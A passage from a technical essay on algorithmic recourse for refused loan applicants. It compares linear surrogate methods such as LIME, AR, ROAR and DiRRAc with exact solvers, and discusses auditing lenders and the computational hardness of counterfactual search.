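Gradient searches provide another indication, since they follow a linear model of the score that they repeatedly update. Croce and colleagues had provably minimal distances for 12,596 of 12,630 traffic signs on the network they had trained to have large linear regions, which should make it an easy case for a gradient search. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a widely used search of this kind, produced alterations at least 10 per cent larger than the minimum for 2,330 images and at least 20 per cent larger for 1,145. The largest excess was 235 per cent.

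*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar pattern on other networks. Among cases in which the exact search finished, the same attack came within 11.6 per cent of the minimum on average when distance was measured by the largest single change, and within 6.2 per cent when it was measured by the sum of absolute changes. On a network trained to resist attacks, however, the exact answers for the digit 9 were 21 to 47 per cent closer than the attack's. The gradient search had first moved away from the nearest solution and then settled on a worse one. It found the minimum after a small initial step in the right direction.

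The errors are large for some individuals, even though these averages would look reassuring in a report on a recourse method. There is no obvious reason to expect a linear search that never updates its slope to do better.

### One success against every failure

A search on a surrogate may find actions, but as Ustun and colleagues warned, it loses AR's ability to prove that a person has no recourse. This is the largest loss, and it affects applicants who have no counterfactual.

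A single query to the model can show that an applicant has recourse if it confirms that one permitted change reverses the decision, whether that change came from a surrogate, a gradient search or a guess. Showing that she has no recourse requires ruling out every change in her action set on the real model.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) builds this into its definition of recourse verification. A method returns "yes" if it finds a permitted action that works, "no" if it proves that every permitted action fails, and otherwise abstains. A search on a surrogate can return "yes" once the action has been checked on the model, but it can never return "no", because a proof that no action works on the surrogate may not hold for the model. For the applicant with 0.9 on both features, a narrow LIME fit gives two coefficients of zero, so AR would report that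 she has no recourse, although a change of 0.35 is enough.

To prove that a person has no reachable counterfactual, Kothari and colleagues list every point the person can reach through permitted actions and query the model on each. This works for any model and requires no access to its weights, but the features must take discrete values. The lists also grow quickly. Five independent features with ten permitted values each give 100,000 points. However, an auditor can reuse the lists for every model the bank considers.

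An incomplete list can still show that an applicant has recourse, sometimes without querying the model. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and the applicant could reach the feature values of 80 of them. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 80 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 80, so the applicant has recourse under that model.

With continuous features, no finite list of changes covers every possibility. If 3,000 random permitted changes all fail, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed, but the nearest counterfactual may be in that small region. For a forest, a finite list is enough if the auditor knows the thresholds, because it needs only one permitted value from each interval between them. For a ReLU network, the exact encoding can supply the proof, subject to the solver's rounding.

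Kothari and colleagues also measured how often "no action found" is wrong when the search is incomplete. They used DiCE, which doesn't fit a linear surrogate but, like methods that do, can't prove that no action exists. The percentages in the first two numeric columns are shares of all the people the model refused.

| Data and model | No recourse exists | DiCE found no action | Share of those who did have recourse |
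|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit, boosted trees | 22.3% | 42.7% | 49% |
| FICO credit, random forest | 31.3% | 50.7% | 39% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 7.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| German credit, random forest | 28.6% | 32.0% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 16.5% | 21.5% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 2.3% | about 100% |

When AR found no action on a logistic regression, there was almost always none to find. This held in every case on the FICO and Give Me Some Credit data, but on the German credit data AR missed an existing action for 1.3 per cent of refused applicants. Kothari and colleagues couldn't run AR on the forests or boosted trees.

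When a search finds recourse, the action it suggests must also be checked to see whether it is permitted. AR and DiCE, as used in these tests, could restrict individual features but couldn't enforce rules that link them, such as that adding two years of account history also adds two years to a person's age. On the FICO data, AR gave an impossible action to 41 per cent of the people refused by the logistic regression. With rules only on individual features, AR found recourse for about 99 per cent of the refused people, when the true figure was 78 per cent.

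### What this means for auditing a lender

Suppose an auditor repeats the kind of audit that Ustun and colleagues ran on linear models, but uses linear surrogates for a bank's neural network. For 780 of 1,000 refused applicants, the search finds a permitted change that reverses the real network's decision. The auditor can state that at least 78 per cent have recourse. The share without recourse could be anything from 0 to 22 per cent, because the search may have missed changes that would work for some or all of the other 220.

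The result is therefore more useful to the bank than to its critics. A bank accused of shutting out a particular customer can refute the charge by finding one change that works, but a regulator can't prove that the model shuts people out from failed surrogate searches, however many there are. If an exact search or a relaxation then proves that 90 of the 220 have no recourse, the range narrows to between 9 and 22 per cent, and the regulator has 90 documented cases.

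Kothari and colleagues recommend running the audit with only the constraints that apply to everyone, such as that nobody gets younger. A proof that nothing works under these constraints still holds for a person who faces additional limits, but a finding that something works may not. They therefore advise using the audit to flag models that deny access, not to certify that a model is safe.

Flagging matters because the harm can perpetuate itself. Lenders learn about repayment only from the people they approve, so an applicant with no route to approval can't produce the evidence that would correct the model. Choosing a different model may reduce the harm with little loss of accuracy. On the FICO data, the forest and the boosted trees predicted about equally well, but the forest left 31 per cent of refused applicants without recourse, compared with 22 per cent for the boosted trees.

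Errors in linear surrogates can also distort comparisons between groups. Ustun and colleagues compared two linear credit models, one trained without anyone under 35. To win approval, the median young adult had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles under that model, against 14 under the other. AR solved each case on the real model, so the difference came from the models themselves. If the models had been networks searched through linear surrogates, the difference might have arisen because the surrogates fitted young people worse, since the training data contained none. The auditor would need lower limits on the distances for young applicants, and upper limits for everyone else, before attributing the difference to the bank's model.

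## Does robustness proved for a surrogate hold for the model?

A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice may need a year to raise her income. By then the bank may have retrained its model, and the new model may refuse her. Robust recourse is a change chosen to stay valid under such a model shift, and it usually has to be larger than the change to the nearest counterfactual. Most of the theory covers linear models. Researchers extend it to neural networks by first fitting a LIME surrogate, so they prove only that the change stays valid under shifts in the surrogate.

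### Robustness as a safety margin

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, ROAR, in 2021. It looks for altered data x′ that minimise

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(w + δ, x′) + λ·c(x, x′)

Here w stands for the surrogate's weights, δ for a shift in them, and Δ for the set of shifts the analyst wants to guard against. The loss ℓ is high when the shifted model refuses x′ and low when it clearly approves. The cost of the change is c, and λ sets how much it counts.

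ROAR finds the shift in Δ that most increases the objective at the current x′, then moves x′ a little in the direction that lowers the objective under that shift. It repeats these two steps until the objective stops improving. Because the problem is non-convex, the final x′ may not be the best one.

The worst shift itself is easy to write down. If each weight can move by up to α, the most damaging shift lowers the weight of every positive feature by α and raises the weight of every negative one. This takes

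α·(|x′₁| + … + |x′_d|)

off the score, so guarding against the whole set amounts to requiring a safety margin of that size. In the earlier linear example, the applicant has income 0.5 and savings 1, her score is 2·income + savings − 4, and her nearest counterfactual raises income by 1. With α = 0.1 she has to raise it by 1.13, which puts her score 0.26 above the threshold.

The margin depends on where zero lies on each feature's scale. Upadhyay and colleagues rescale continuous features to have a mean of zero, so someone whose altered data are close to average on every feature gets almost no margin, unless the intercept can shift too.

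The retrained network's score at x′ can be lower than the surrogate's because the surrogate overestimates the current network's score there, because retraining lowers that score, or both. The counterfactual remains valid if the overestimate and the drop together are no larger than the robustness margin, which is the amount by which the surrogate's score at x′ exceeds the decision threshold. One query to the current network reveals the overestimate, but the drop can't be measured before retraining. The more the surrogate overestimates the score, the less of the margin is left to cover retraining.

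### ROAR after real shifts

Upadhyay and colleagues trained models on three datasets, then trained new ones on shifted versions of the data. The shifted version of the German credit data corrected coding errors, that of the small-business loans came from later years, and that of the student grades came from a second school. Each cell in the table gives the share of changes that worked on the current model, the share that worked on the new one, and the average sum of absolute changes.

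| Method and model | German credit | Small-business loans | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR on LIME, network | 16%, 31%, 0.38 | 59%, 65%, 1.39 | 76%, 83%, 9.02 |
| ROAR on LIME, network | 78%, 72%, 1.83 | 98%, 97%, 4.90 | 100%, 97%, 21.05 |
| Wachter's method, network | 100%, 47%, 0.55 | 100%, 52%, 3.78 | 100%, 48%, 10.09 |
| ROAR, logistic regression | 100%, 94%, 3.13 | 99%, 98%, 3.14 | 100%, 67%, 10.88 |

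The margin helps. Wachter's gradient method searches the real network and always or nearly always succeeds there, but about half of its changes fail on the new network. ROAR's changes work on the new network much more often, but they are 1.3 to 3.3 times as large.

The robustness guarantee did not hold for the German credit network. Δ includes a shift of zero, so a change that is robust for a model must also work on the current model. ROAR's changes did so for 99 to 100 per cent of people on the logistic regressions, but 22 per cent failed on the current German credit network. Retraining can't explain those failures, so most of them presumably come from LIME's approximation of the network.

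AR's changes worked more often on the new networks than on the old ones, so some must have failed on the old networks but worked on the new ones. The success rate on the new model includes these changes, so it is not quite a survival rate.

Upadhyay and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that a model shift invalidates ordinary recourse, and an upper limit on the extra cost of robust recourse. Both theorems describe shifts in linear weights, and the second assumes that the search has found the best answer, which ROAR can't ensure.

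ARAR, a method designed for linear classifiers, failed more completely on networks. It guards against errors in a person's data instead of model shifts. When Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) tried it on a neural network in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, its validity fell as low as 2 per cent.

### When no margin is large enough

A larger α can compensate for a surrogate whose direction is roughly right, but not for one that leads to changing the wrong feature. The earlier network subtracts 2·max(0, income − 1) from the applicant's score, so income above 1 adds nothing. A surrogate fitted near the applicant has weights of 2 and 1. With α = 0.1, the robust change raises her income by 1.13. The result is an approval under every shifted surrogate in the set, but the network gives it a score of −1, so she is rejected even before any retraining.

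Suppose the analyst raises α and still requires approval under every shift. Up to α = 1.5, the search still recommends raising only the applicant's income, and the real score stays at −1. Between 1.5 and 2, it also recommends that she give up her savings, because the worst shift makes the weight on savings negative. From 2 upwards, no change satisfies every shifted surrogate. Yet she could get the loan by raising her income by 0.5 and her savings by 1.

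### Why retraining is not a shift in the surrogate

A surrogate that matches the current network perfectly near the applicant can still miss changes made by retraining. Suppose the current network computes 2·income + savings − 4 for everyone like her, so the robust advice of income +1.13 works. The bank then retrains, and the new network gives the same scores up to an income of 1.2 but adds nothing for income beyond that. A surrogate fitted close to her is identical before and after retraining, so the model shift measured by its weights is zero, well within α = 0.1. But when she follows the advice, her score is now −0.6 and the bank refuses her.

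Retraining can move the points where a ReLU network's slope changes, and a linear surrogate has no parameter that represents them. A network with seven inputs and hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, an architecture common in this literature, has 25,901 weights and biases, while its surrogate has eight coefficients. No general rule converts a change in the network's parameters into a limit on the change in the surrogate's coefficients, and the conversion would differ from person to person because each has their own surrogate.

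The set Δ also contains shifts that retraining is unlikely to cause. The worst one moves every weight against the applicant by the full amount, even if the resulting model would predict repayment badly. She may therefore have to make larger changes to guard against models that no bank would use, and still be unprotected against models that a bank would use.

### DiRRAc and the spread of ten surrogates

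One way to be less pessimistic is to consider how likely each shift is. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action*, treat the future weights as random. Their method, DiRRAc, needs only an estimate of the weights' mean and covariance. It limits the size of the change to the input and minimises the highest probability of refusal under any distribution whose mean and covariance are close to the estimates.

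If the estimates are exactly right, the formula reduces to the bound that Bui and colleagues used for their boundary-fitted plane. The chance of refusal is then at most 20 per cent when the average score is two standard deviations above the threshold. Allowing for errors in the estimates raises this limit.

For logistic regression, the researchers trained 100 models on random subsets of the data and measured how much the weights varied, which is a reasonable way to simulate retraining. For a network, they ran LIME ten times for each person, with 1,000 samples per run, and took the mean and covariance of the ten sets of coefficients. The network was the same in all ten runs, so this covariance measures LIME's sampling noise. Drawing more samples would shrink it towards zero without making the bank's next model any more predictable. Ten runs are also too few to determine a full covariance matrix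 for ten or more coefficients.

DiRRAc still did well on networks. The cells below are in the same order as before, and success on the new networks is averaged over ten retrainings.

| Method, network | German credit | Small-business loans | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR on LIME | 72%, 71%, 1.05 | 65%, 60%, 0.53 | 66%, 53%, 0.53 |
| ROAR on LIME | 60%, 69%, 2.52 | 97%, 97%, 4.05 | 97%, 95%, 6.30 |
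| DiRRAc on LIME | 78%, 75%, 1.14 | 93%, 93%, 1.10 | 97%, 97%, 1.12 |
| Wachter's method | 100%, 55%, 0.20 | 100%, 61%, 0.30 | 100%, 43%, 0.40 |

DiRRAc's changes were less than half the size of ROAR's and worked on the retrained networks about as often, or more often on German credit. But retraining used the original training data plus a random tenth of the shifted data, so the new networks may not have differed much from the old one. DiRRAc's failures also came mostly from the surrogate. On German credit, 22 per cent of its changes failed on the current network, and retraining lowered the success rate by only 3 more points. On logistic regression, its changes always worked on the current model and on 95 to 100 per cent of the new ones.

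### Optimal answers to the surrogate's problem

ROAR's failures on networks could in principle come from its search, which can stop at a poor solution. Later algorithms rule out that explanation. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) solves ROAR's optimisation problem exactly for generalised linear models when each weight can shift by up to α.

Their algorithm relies on the fact that the worst shift depends only on the sign of each feature. Starting from the person's own data, it changes the feature with the largest weight under the worst shift. If the feature reaches zero, the worst shift for its weight changes direction, so the algorithm stops there, updates the shift and picks the best feature again. It finishes when the penalty for a further change would exceed the gain. Each pick takes the best remaining gain per unit of change, and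 these gains only fall as the algorithm proceeds, so it reaches the true optimum.

The "learning-augmented" part lets the analyst supply a prediction of the next model, for instance one based on the bank's plan to tighten its policy. A parameter sets how far to trust the prediction. The proof of optimality covers only complete trust and complete distrust.

For networks, the algorithm begins by fitting a surrogate with LIME. Kayastha and colleagues report that the surrogates' average fidelity, among people who received recourse, was 0.93 on synthetic data, 0.54 on small-business loans and 0.02 on German credit. The paper doesn't define fidelity, but it is probably the measure that LIME's software calculates, which is the share of weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate explains. If so, the surrogates for German credit explain on average only 2 per cent of that variation,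 and the proof of optimality applies to a model that barely resembles the network.

The algorithm still found changes with high validity on the German credit network, but they were larger than those found by a method that uses no linear surrogate. A large enough change in roughly the right direction may succeed even when the surrogate is nearly useless for locating the boundary.

Kyaw and colleagues' algorithm limits the total shift across all weights instead of the shift in each one, so the margin becomes α times the largest absolute feature value. In the linear example with α = 0.1, the applicant has to raise her income by 1.08 instead of 1.13. They compare methods by "price", which is the loss under the worst shift plus λ times the cost of the change. On logistic regressions, the per-weight limit raised the price by 14 to 210 per cent. Some of that difference comes from the total limit's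 weaker protection. With seven weights and α = 0.1, the per-weight limit allows a total shift of 0.7, while the total limit allows only 0.1.

On networks, the average price was far higher under the per-weight limit than under the total limit. In one German credit setting with α = 0.1, it was 65.5 under the per-weight limit and 1.60 under the total limit. Shifting each weight of a small surrogate by 0.1 couldn't produce a price of 65.5, because leaving the applicant's data unchanged would give a far lower one. The worst-case search must have altered the network's own weights, and moving nearly 26,000 of them by 0.1 each is enough to wreck a network, even though the same α changes the surrogate only mildly.

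These results also suggest that an algorithm that is optimal for the surrogate may not be optimal for the network. On logistic regressions, the exact algorithm for the per-weight limit had a lower price than ROAR in all eight settings. On networks, ROAR had the lower average price in four of the eight, though the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between runs. Under the total limit, Kyaw and colleagues' own algorithm kept its advantage over ROAR on networks. But no method reached 100 per cent validity against the worst-case networks for the small-business data, whereas theirs did against the worst-case logistic regressions.

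### Doing without a linear surrogate

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Bayesian Recourse* that a change robust for the linear approximation need not be robust for the network. They also point out that LIME's coefficients are unstable and not always local.

Their alternative begins like the boundary-fitted plane of Bui and colleagues, with 200 labelled samples from a ball around a nearby boundary point, but it fits no plane to them. It looks for the x′ that minimises

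Σ exp(−‖x′ − z‖²/2h²) over refused samples z ÷ Σ exp(−‖x′ − z‖²/2h²) over approved samples z

within a set distance of the applicant or of the boundary point. The ratio is low where approved samples are dense and refused ones are far away. The bandwidth h sets how quickly a sample's influence fades.

To add robustness, the method lets each sample move a limited distance and lets its influence spread. In the worst case, refused samples move towards x′ and approved samples move away from it. This worst case provably splits into a separate two-variable problem for each sample, however many features there are. These problems are non-convex, but gradient descent can handle them.

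The resulting boundary can curve, so the method avoids the error of fitting a plane to a curved boundary. It is still an approximation, because its only information about the network comes from 200 labelled points. Moving those points is also not equivalent to retraining the network, and neither is shifting a surrogate's weights. The proof bounds the ratio over all allowed sample movements, but it doesn't establish which retrained networks correspond to those movements.

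In their own tests on networks, the method balanced cost and survival as well as or better than ROAR, whether ROAR used LIME or the boundary surrogate of Laugel and colleagues. The later comparison by Kayastha and colleagues is more favourable to linear surrogates. Their algorithm matched or beat Robust Bayesian Recourse on the networks where LIME's fidelity was 0.93 and 0.54, and did clearly worse only where it was 0.02. Three networks on three different datasets can't establish how much fidelity is enough, but they suggest that a mediocre surrogate can be adequate.

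Linear methods are also much faster. Computing a robust recourse took an average of 0.001 seconds with the algorithm of Kayastha and colleagues, 1 second with ROAR and 40 seconds with Robust Bayesian Recourse, although for networks the time to run LIME is extra. On logistic regressions, where a linear description is exact, Robust Bayesian Recourse sometimes had lower validity than ROAR.

### Guarding against equally good models

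A different approach is to choose the set of future models by how well they fit the data. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2025), in *ElliCE*, start from the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within ε of the lowest possible. They approximate it by an ellipsoid around the current weights θ:

½·(θ′ − θ)ᵀ H (θ′ − θ) ≤ ε

The matrix H records how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Where the data determine a weight precisely, the loss rises steeply and the ellipsoid is narrow. Where many values fit almost equally well, it is wide. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

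θ·x′ − √(2ε·x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

This again subtracts a margin, but the margin now comes from the training data. In the linear example, suppose the loss has curvature 2 for the income weight and 0.5 for the savings weight, with no interaction between them, and ε is 0.01. At the nearest counterfactual, with income 1.5 and savings 1, the margin is √(0.02·(2.25/2 + 1/0.5)) = 0.25. Some model that fits nearly as well therefore gives her a score of −0.25, so she needs a larger change. Savings contribute more to this margin than income does, despite their smaller value, because the data constrain their weight less.

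For a network, ElliCE freezes every layer except the last and applies the same formula to the last layer's weights, using the preceding layer's outputs in place of the features. The search recomputes those outputs as x′ moves, so it always uses the real network at the proposed point, whereas a LIME-based method relies on a linear model fitted at the starting point. The current network is in the ellipsoid, so any change that meets ElliCE's condition gives the desired outcome on it, which ROAR on LIME can't guarantee.

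The guarantee covers changes to the last layer when the earlier layers stay fixed, but retraining usually changes all of them. In the network with 25,901 parameters, the last layer has 201. Turbal and colleagues also prove that the best robust change is unique and stable for linear models. For networks, these results hold only for changes to the last layer's inputs, and may fail for changes to a person's actual features.

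The experiments comparing ElliCE with ROAR go beyond the guarantee by retraining whole networks from different random seeds. A change counts as robust only if every network in a collection gives the changed input the desired outcome. On diabetes data, 98 per cent of ElliCE's changes were robust, compared with 86 per cent of ROAR's, but ElliCE's were longer, with an average Euclidean distance of 2.15 against 1.86. When the collection was made by slightly perturbing the network's weights, the shares were 98 and 31 per cent, and ElliCE's changes were 1.7 times as long as ROAR's.

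All the models in these collections fit the original data almost equally well, which suits ElliCE's assumptions. A bank that retrains after a recession may get a model that fits the old data badly and so lies outside the ellipsoid. ROAR's cruder set might include such a model. Success against seed changes therefore doesn't establish success against new data, or vice versa.

Turbal and colleagues compare ElliCE with a method that proves robustness for the network itself, without a surrogate. The method lets every weight and bias vary within an interval and uses a mixed-integer program to check that the decision holds for all values in those intervals. When both methods could recommend only the data of real people, the interval method's changes passed 96 to 100 per cent of the tests on FICO and German credit networks, nearly matching ElliCE. The interval method took 242 seconds on the FICO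 data, against 1.8 for ElliCE. Its proof covers only retraining that keeps every weight within its interval, and the analyst has to choose the intervals before the bank has trained the next model.

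## How hard exact search is, and what that implies for approximations

People usually defend linear approximations by saying that exact search takes too long. Whether this is true depends on how hard the search can get in theory and how long it takes on models a lender might use.

A method is fast, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

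Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey the known results for different types of model. The table combines them with the results for linear models. (A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases.)

| Model | Continuous features | Yes/no or stepwise features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | formula or linear program | NP-hard if costs differ, but easy to approximate |
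| Single decision tree | easy, one check per leaf | easy, one check per leaf |
| ReLU network | NP-hard | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| Random forest or boosted trees | NP-hard | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| Nearest neighbours | NP-hard for the sum of absolute changes, polynomial for Euclidean distance | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |

Combining several linear models can also make the search NP-hard again, so an analyst who improves a surrogate this way may lose its main advantage.

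### Linear models with discrete changes

Ustun and colleagues describe the search behind AR as a "hard discrete optimization problem". If each change available to an applicant adds a fixed amount to her score and has a fixed cost, finding the lowest-cost set that covers her shortfall is the minimum knapsack problem. In the ordinary knapsack problem, a hiker packs the most valuable items that stay within a weight limit. The minimum version is the same problem stated as a choice of what to leave behind. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022), which uses the knapsack problem in a proof about a different recourse question, credits Karp with showing in 1972 that the knapsack problem is NP-hard.

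Choosing changes by how much score they add per unit of cost can miss the lowest-cost combination. The applicant is 10 points short. One change adds 9 points at a cost of 8, and two others each add 5 points at a cost of 5. The first adds the most per unit of cost, but it leaves her 1 point short, so she needs another change, for a total cost of 13. The other two together close the gap at a cost of 10.

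This hardness is mild, because the analyst can get as close to the minimum cost as she likes. If costs are whole numbers, she can build a table of the largest gain available at each total cost, adding one feature at a time. The table is too long only when the costs have many digits, and rounding shortens it. Let n be the number of features and c the cost of the most expensive single change in the best answer. Rounding every cost up to a multiple of εc/n adds at most εc in total, which is at most a fraction ε of the minimum. The table then needs about n²/ε rows. She doesn't know c, so she tries each possible value in turn. For 20 features and an error of at most 1 per cent, each table has about 40,000 rows.

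Some cost functions make the problem easy. If every change costs the same, it can be solved by making the changes with the largest gains first, which is why Artelt and colleagues list linear models with yes/no features as solvable in polynomial time. If the cost is the largest single change, as with AR's maximum percentile shift, one can cap the size of each change, make the best allowed change to every feature, and look for the lowest cap at which the prediction flips.

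Rules that link features, such as "at least one of these three must change", can encode any logic puzzle, so finding even one permitted action can be NP-hard, and then no approximation is guaranteed either. Plausibility conditions can also make the search NP-hard, even over a linear model, if the features are yes/no and a ReLU network determines which inputs are plausible. Replacing the real model with a linear one therefore doesn't ensure an easy search, although AR has been fast in practice.

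### Why approximation is hard for networks and forests

An NP-hard problem may still have a fast method that always comes close to the best answer. For ReLU networks, however, Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a counterfactual whose distance from the original input is within a factor of about ln n of the minimum. Here n is the number of units in the network, and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. For 1,000 units, the factor is about 7.

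In January 2026, Artelt and colleagues proved a much stronger result for models with yes/no inputs. They use a version of the search that trades off two goals in one sum, which the method tries to minimise:

(h(x′) − y)² + λ·cost(x′)

Here h(x′) is the model's output, y is the output the person wants, and λ sets how much cost matters. Let n be the size of the model and p any polynomial. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, for additive tree models such as random forests, and for nearest-neighbour models. The theorem also assumes that the largest possible cost is at most polynomial in n.

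The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a model. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy them all. 3-SAT is NP-hard. The network has two inputs for each variable, one meaning "true" and one meaning "false", and two kinds of hidden unit:

- For each clause, a unit computes max(0, M − M·(a + b + c)), where a, b and c are the inputs that would satisfy it. The unit outputs 0 if at least one is on and M if none is.
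- For each variable, a unit computes max(0, M·(t + f − 1)), which is M if the variable is marked both true and false, and otherwise 0.

The network adds up these outputs, giving 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle and at least M if they don't. The search starts with every input off and aims for an output of 0. If M is large enough, the squared error of any wrong answer breaks the guarantee, so an algorithm with the guarantee would have to solve the puzzle whenever a solution exists. M may be enormous, but it has few enough digits that writing down the network is quick.

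For forests, each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables, so the problem is hard even with shallow trees, provided there are many of them. The same construction works with continuous features, since comparing a feature with one threshold has two possible results.

The proof of the 2^p(n) factor relies on the difficulty of finding any change that works, so the factor doesn't mean that fast methods recommend changes that are exponentially too large. If there are d yes/no features that count equally toward the size of a change, any change that works is at most d times as large as the smallest one that does.

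If costs differ, however, the distance itself is hard to approximate. We can add to the puzzle one change that always wins approval but costs B, while each of the others costs 1. If a puzzle with v variables has a solution, the cheapest working change costs at most v; otherwise it costs B. A fast method that always came within a factor smaller than B/v would find a solution whenever one existed. We can make B, and so this factor, as large as we like.

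### What the theorem implies for surrogates

Fitting a linear surrogate and searching it approximately takes polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, every such method must miss the nearest counterfactual by a wide margin on some models. LIME samples at random, so applying this argument to it also requires the common assumption that randomness doesn't make NP-hard problems fast to solve. A better kernel width or sampling region may help on many models, but it can't fix all of them.

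Methods that only query the model have a further limit, which doesn't depend on any conjecture. Suppose a model approves only one combination of 30 yes/no answers. There are more than a billion combinations, so 5,000 random samples have about a 1 in 215,000 chance of including the approved one. If the queries return only decisions, the surrogate is almost certainly fitted to refusals alone. If they return the model's score, and the analyst knows that the score is linear, she can calculate all 30 weights and the intercept from 31 queries and then work out the approved combination.

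That knowledge makes the second case easy. A guarantee for a fast surrogate method must come from either an assumption about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its slope changes, or a check on the model itself.

None of this shows that ordinary credit models are hard to search, because the proof uses networks designed to encode puzzles rather than networks trained on repayment records. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics often give useful explanations, and they call for research on average cases. They also suggest that some organisations whose applications demand exact answers may have to avoid certain types of model.

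Even the logic problems behind the proof are often manageable in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues translated boosted trees into logical formulas with up to 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses, and their solver still finished every search for a minimal set of features.

### What exact solvers can handle in 2026

| Model | Size | Time limit per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks, Ignatiev and colleagues | 24 hidden units, up to 1,121 parameters | 5 minutes | all 3,755 solved, for minimal sets of features and not nearest counterfactuals |
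| Forests and boosted trees, Khouna and colleagues | 100 trees of depth 5 | 15 minutes | over 99% solved by each of two methods |
| Forests with a precomputed map, Khouna and colleagues | up to 1,000 trees of depth 10 | none, but up to 5 minutes to prepare each forest | every answer proved nearest |

Exact search becomes difficult on larger networks. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran the two mixed-integer programs of Mohammadi and colleagues on networks with 2, 4 or 8 layers of 64 units, trained on credit, census and bail data. With a limit of 60 seconds, the programs proved that an answer was nearest in 3,448 of 5,400 cases (64 per cent). The share was 75 per cent when distance was the largest single change, 60 per cent for the sum of absolute changes and 57 per cent for Euclidean distance. Pal and colleagues also trained networks with 16 and 32 layers but didn't try the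 exact programs on them because of the computation required.

In the worst case, the time an exact search takes doubles with every unit added to the network. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a search that moves from one linear region of a network to the next. The work is proportional to the number of units n if the first neighbouring region contains a counterfactual, and to 2^n if the search has to visit every region. The calculations can run in parallel, but in the worst case, doubling the number of computers allows only one more unit in the same time. Extra layers make the search harder than their number of units alone would, because the bounds on each unit get looser in later layers.

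Forests have the same exponential worst case, but running time grew much more slowly in recent tests. On breast cancer data, Khouna and colleagues needed 595 seconds to build a complete map for 100 trees of depth 10, and 6,633 seconds, about 11 times as long, for 1,000 trees. On diabetes data, the same increase in trees only quadrupled the time. Increasing the maximum depth from 8 to 12 raised the time by 1 per cent on the breast cancer data and 32 per cent on the diabetes data. Both datasets are small, so the trees presumably stop growing before they reach the depth limit and reuse many of the same thresholds.

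Extra requirements can slow the search more than extra depth did there. When Khouna and colleagues required plausible answers, their constraint program's median times across ten datasets rose from 1.4–12 seconds to 9–43 seconds. Exact search may still be too slow for forests of fully grown trees on data with many numerical features. OCEAN often ran out of time on such forests in 2023, and neither set of 2026 tests included them.

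### How close a repeated linear search comes

Pal and colleagues used the exact answers to test their own heuristic, DASH, which relies on linear approximations but repeatedly renews and checks them. DASH first changes single features. At the most promising results, it computes the network's slope and uses it to predict where the decision boundary lies, starting from those results and from the person's original data. It tests every candidate on the real network and keeps up to 16 unsuccessful ones as starting points for the next round. After at most ten rounds, it tries to shrink the best working change.

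DASH found a working change in all 3,448 cases with a proven minimum. Its change was within 5 per cent of that minimum in 99 per cent of cases when measured by the sum of absolute changes, 96 per cent by Euclidean distance and 92 per cent by the largest single change. The median search took 0.06 seconds across all depths up to 32 layers. These networks were evidently far from the worst case. But the comparison leaves out the 36 per cent of people for whom the exact solver did not finish, so their minimum is unknown and they may be the harder cases.

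These results support searches that use many linear approximations and check each one. They provide little evidence about fitting a single LIME surrogate and relying on its answer. DASH also needs the network's slopes, and it can't prove that a person has no recourse.

### Where surrogates are still needed

Exact search may not be feasible for large networks. Pal and colleagues ran DASH on a network with more than 100,000 parameters, trained on gene activity data, and could compare it only with other heuristics. But anyone who has the network's weights can use a search like DASH, so an analyst doesn't need a fitted surrogate just because the network is large.

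The case for surrogates is stronger when an outsider can only query the model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) classifies methods by whether they need the model's full workings, its gradients or only its outputs. AR's integer program needs the full workings, so an outsider can use it only on a surrogate. GrowingSpheres needs only outputs, but its random search doesn't handle an action set the way AR does.

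If the applicant has few permitted changes, an outsider can still search exactly by querying the model on every combination, as Kothari and colleagues do. Four features with eight permitted values each give 4,096 combinations, fewer than the 5,000 samples that LIME may use for one surrogate. Ten such features give more than a billion, which makes a surrogate attractive again.

### How to measure the cost

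Published times don't show whether surrogates save enough computation to justify their errors. In 2021, AR-LIME took an average of 1.6 seconds per person on a small network trained on census data. In 2026, the constraint program of Khouna and colleagues took a median of 4.6 seconds for a 100-tree forest on census data. The models and computers were different, so the times aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a huge saving on forests of that size.

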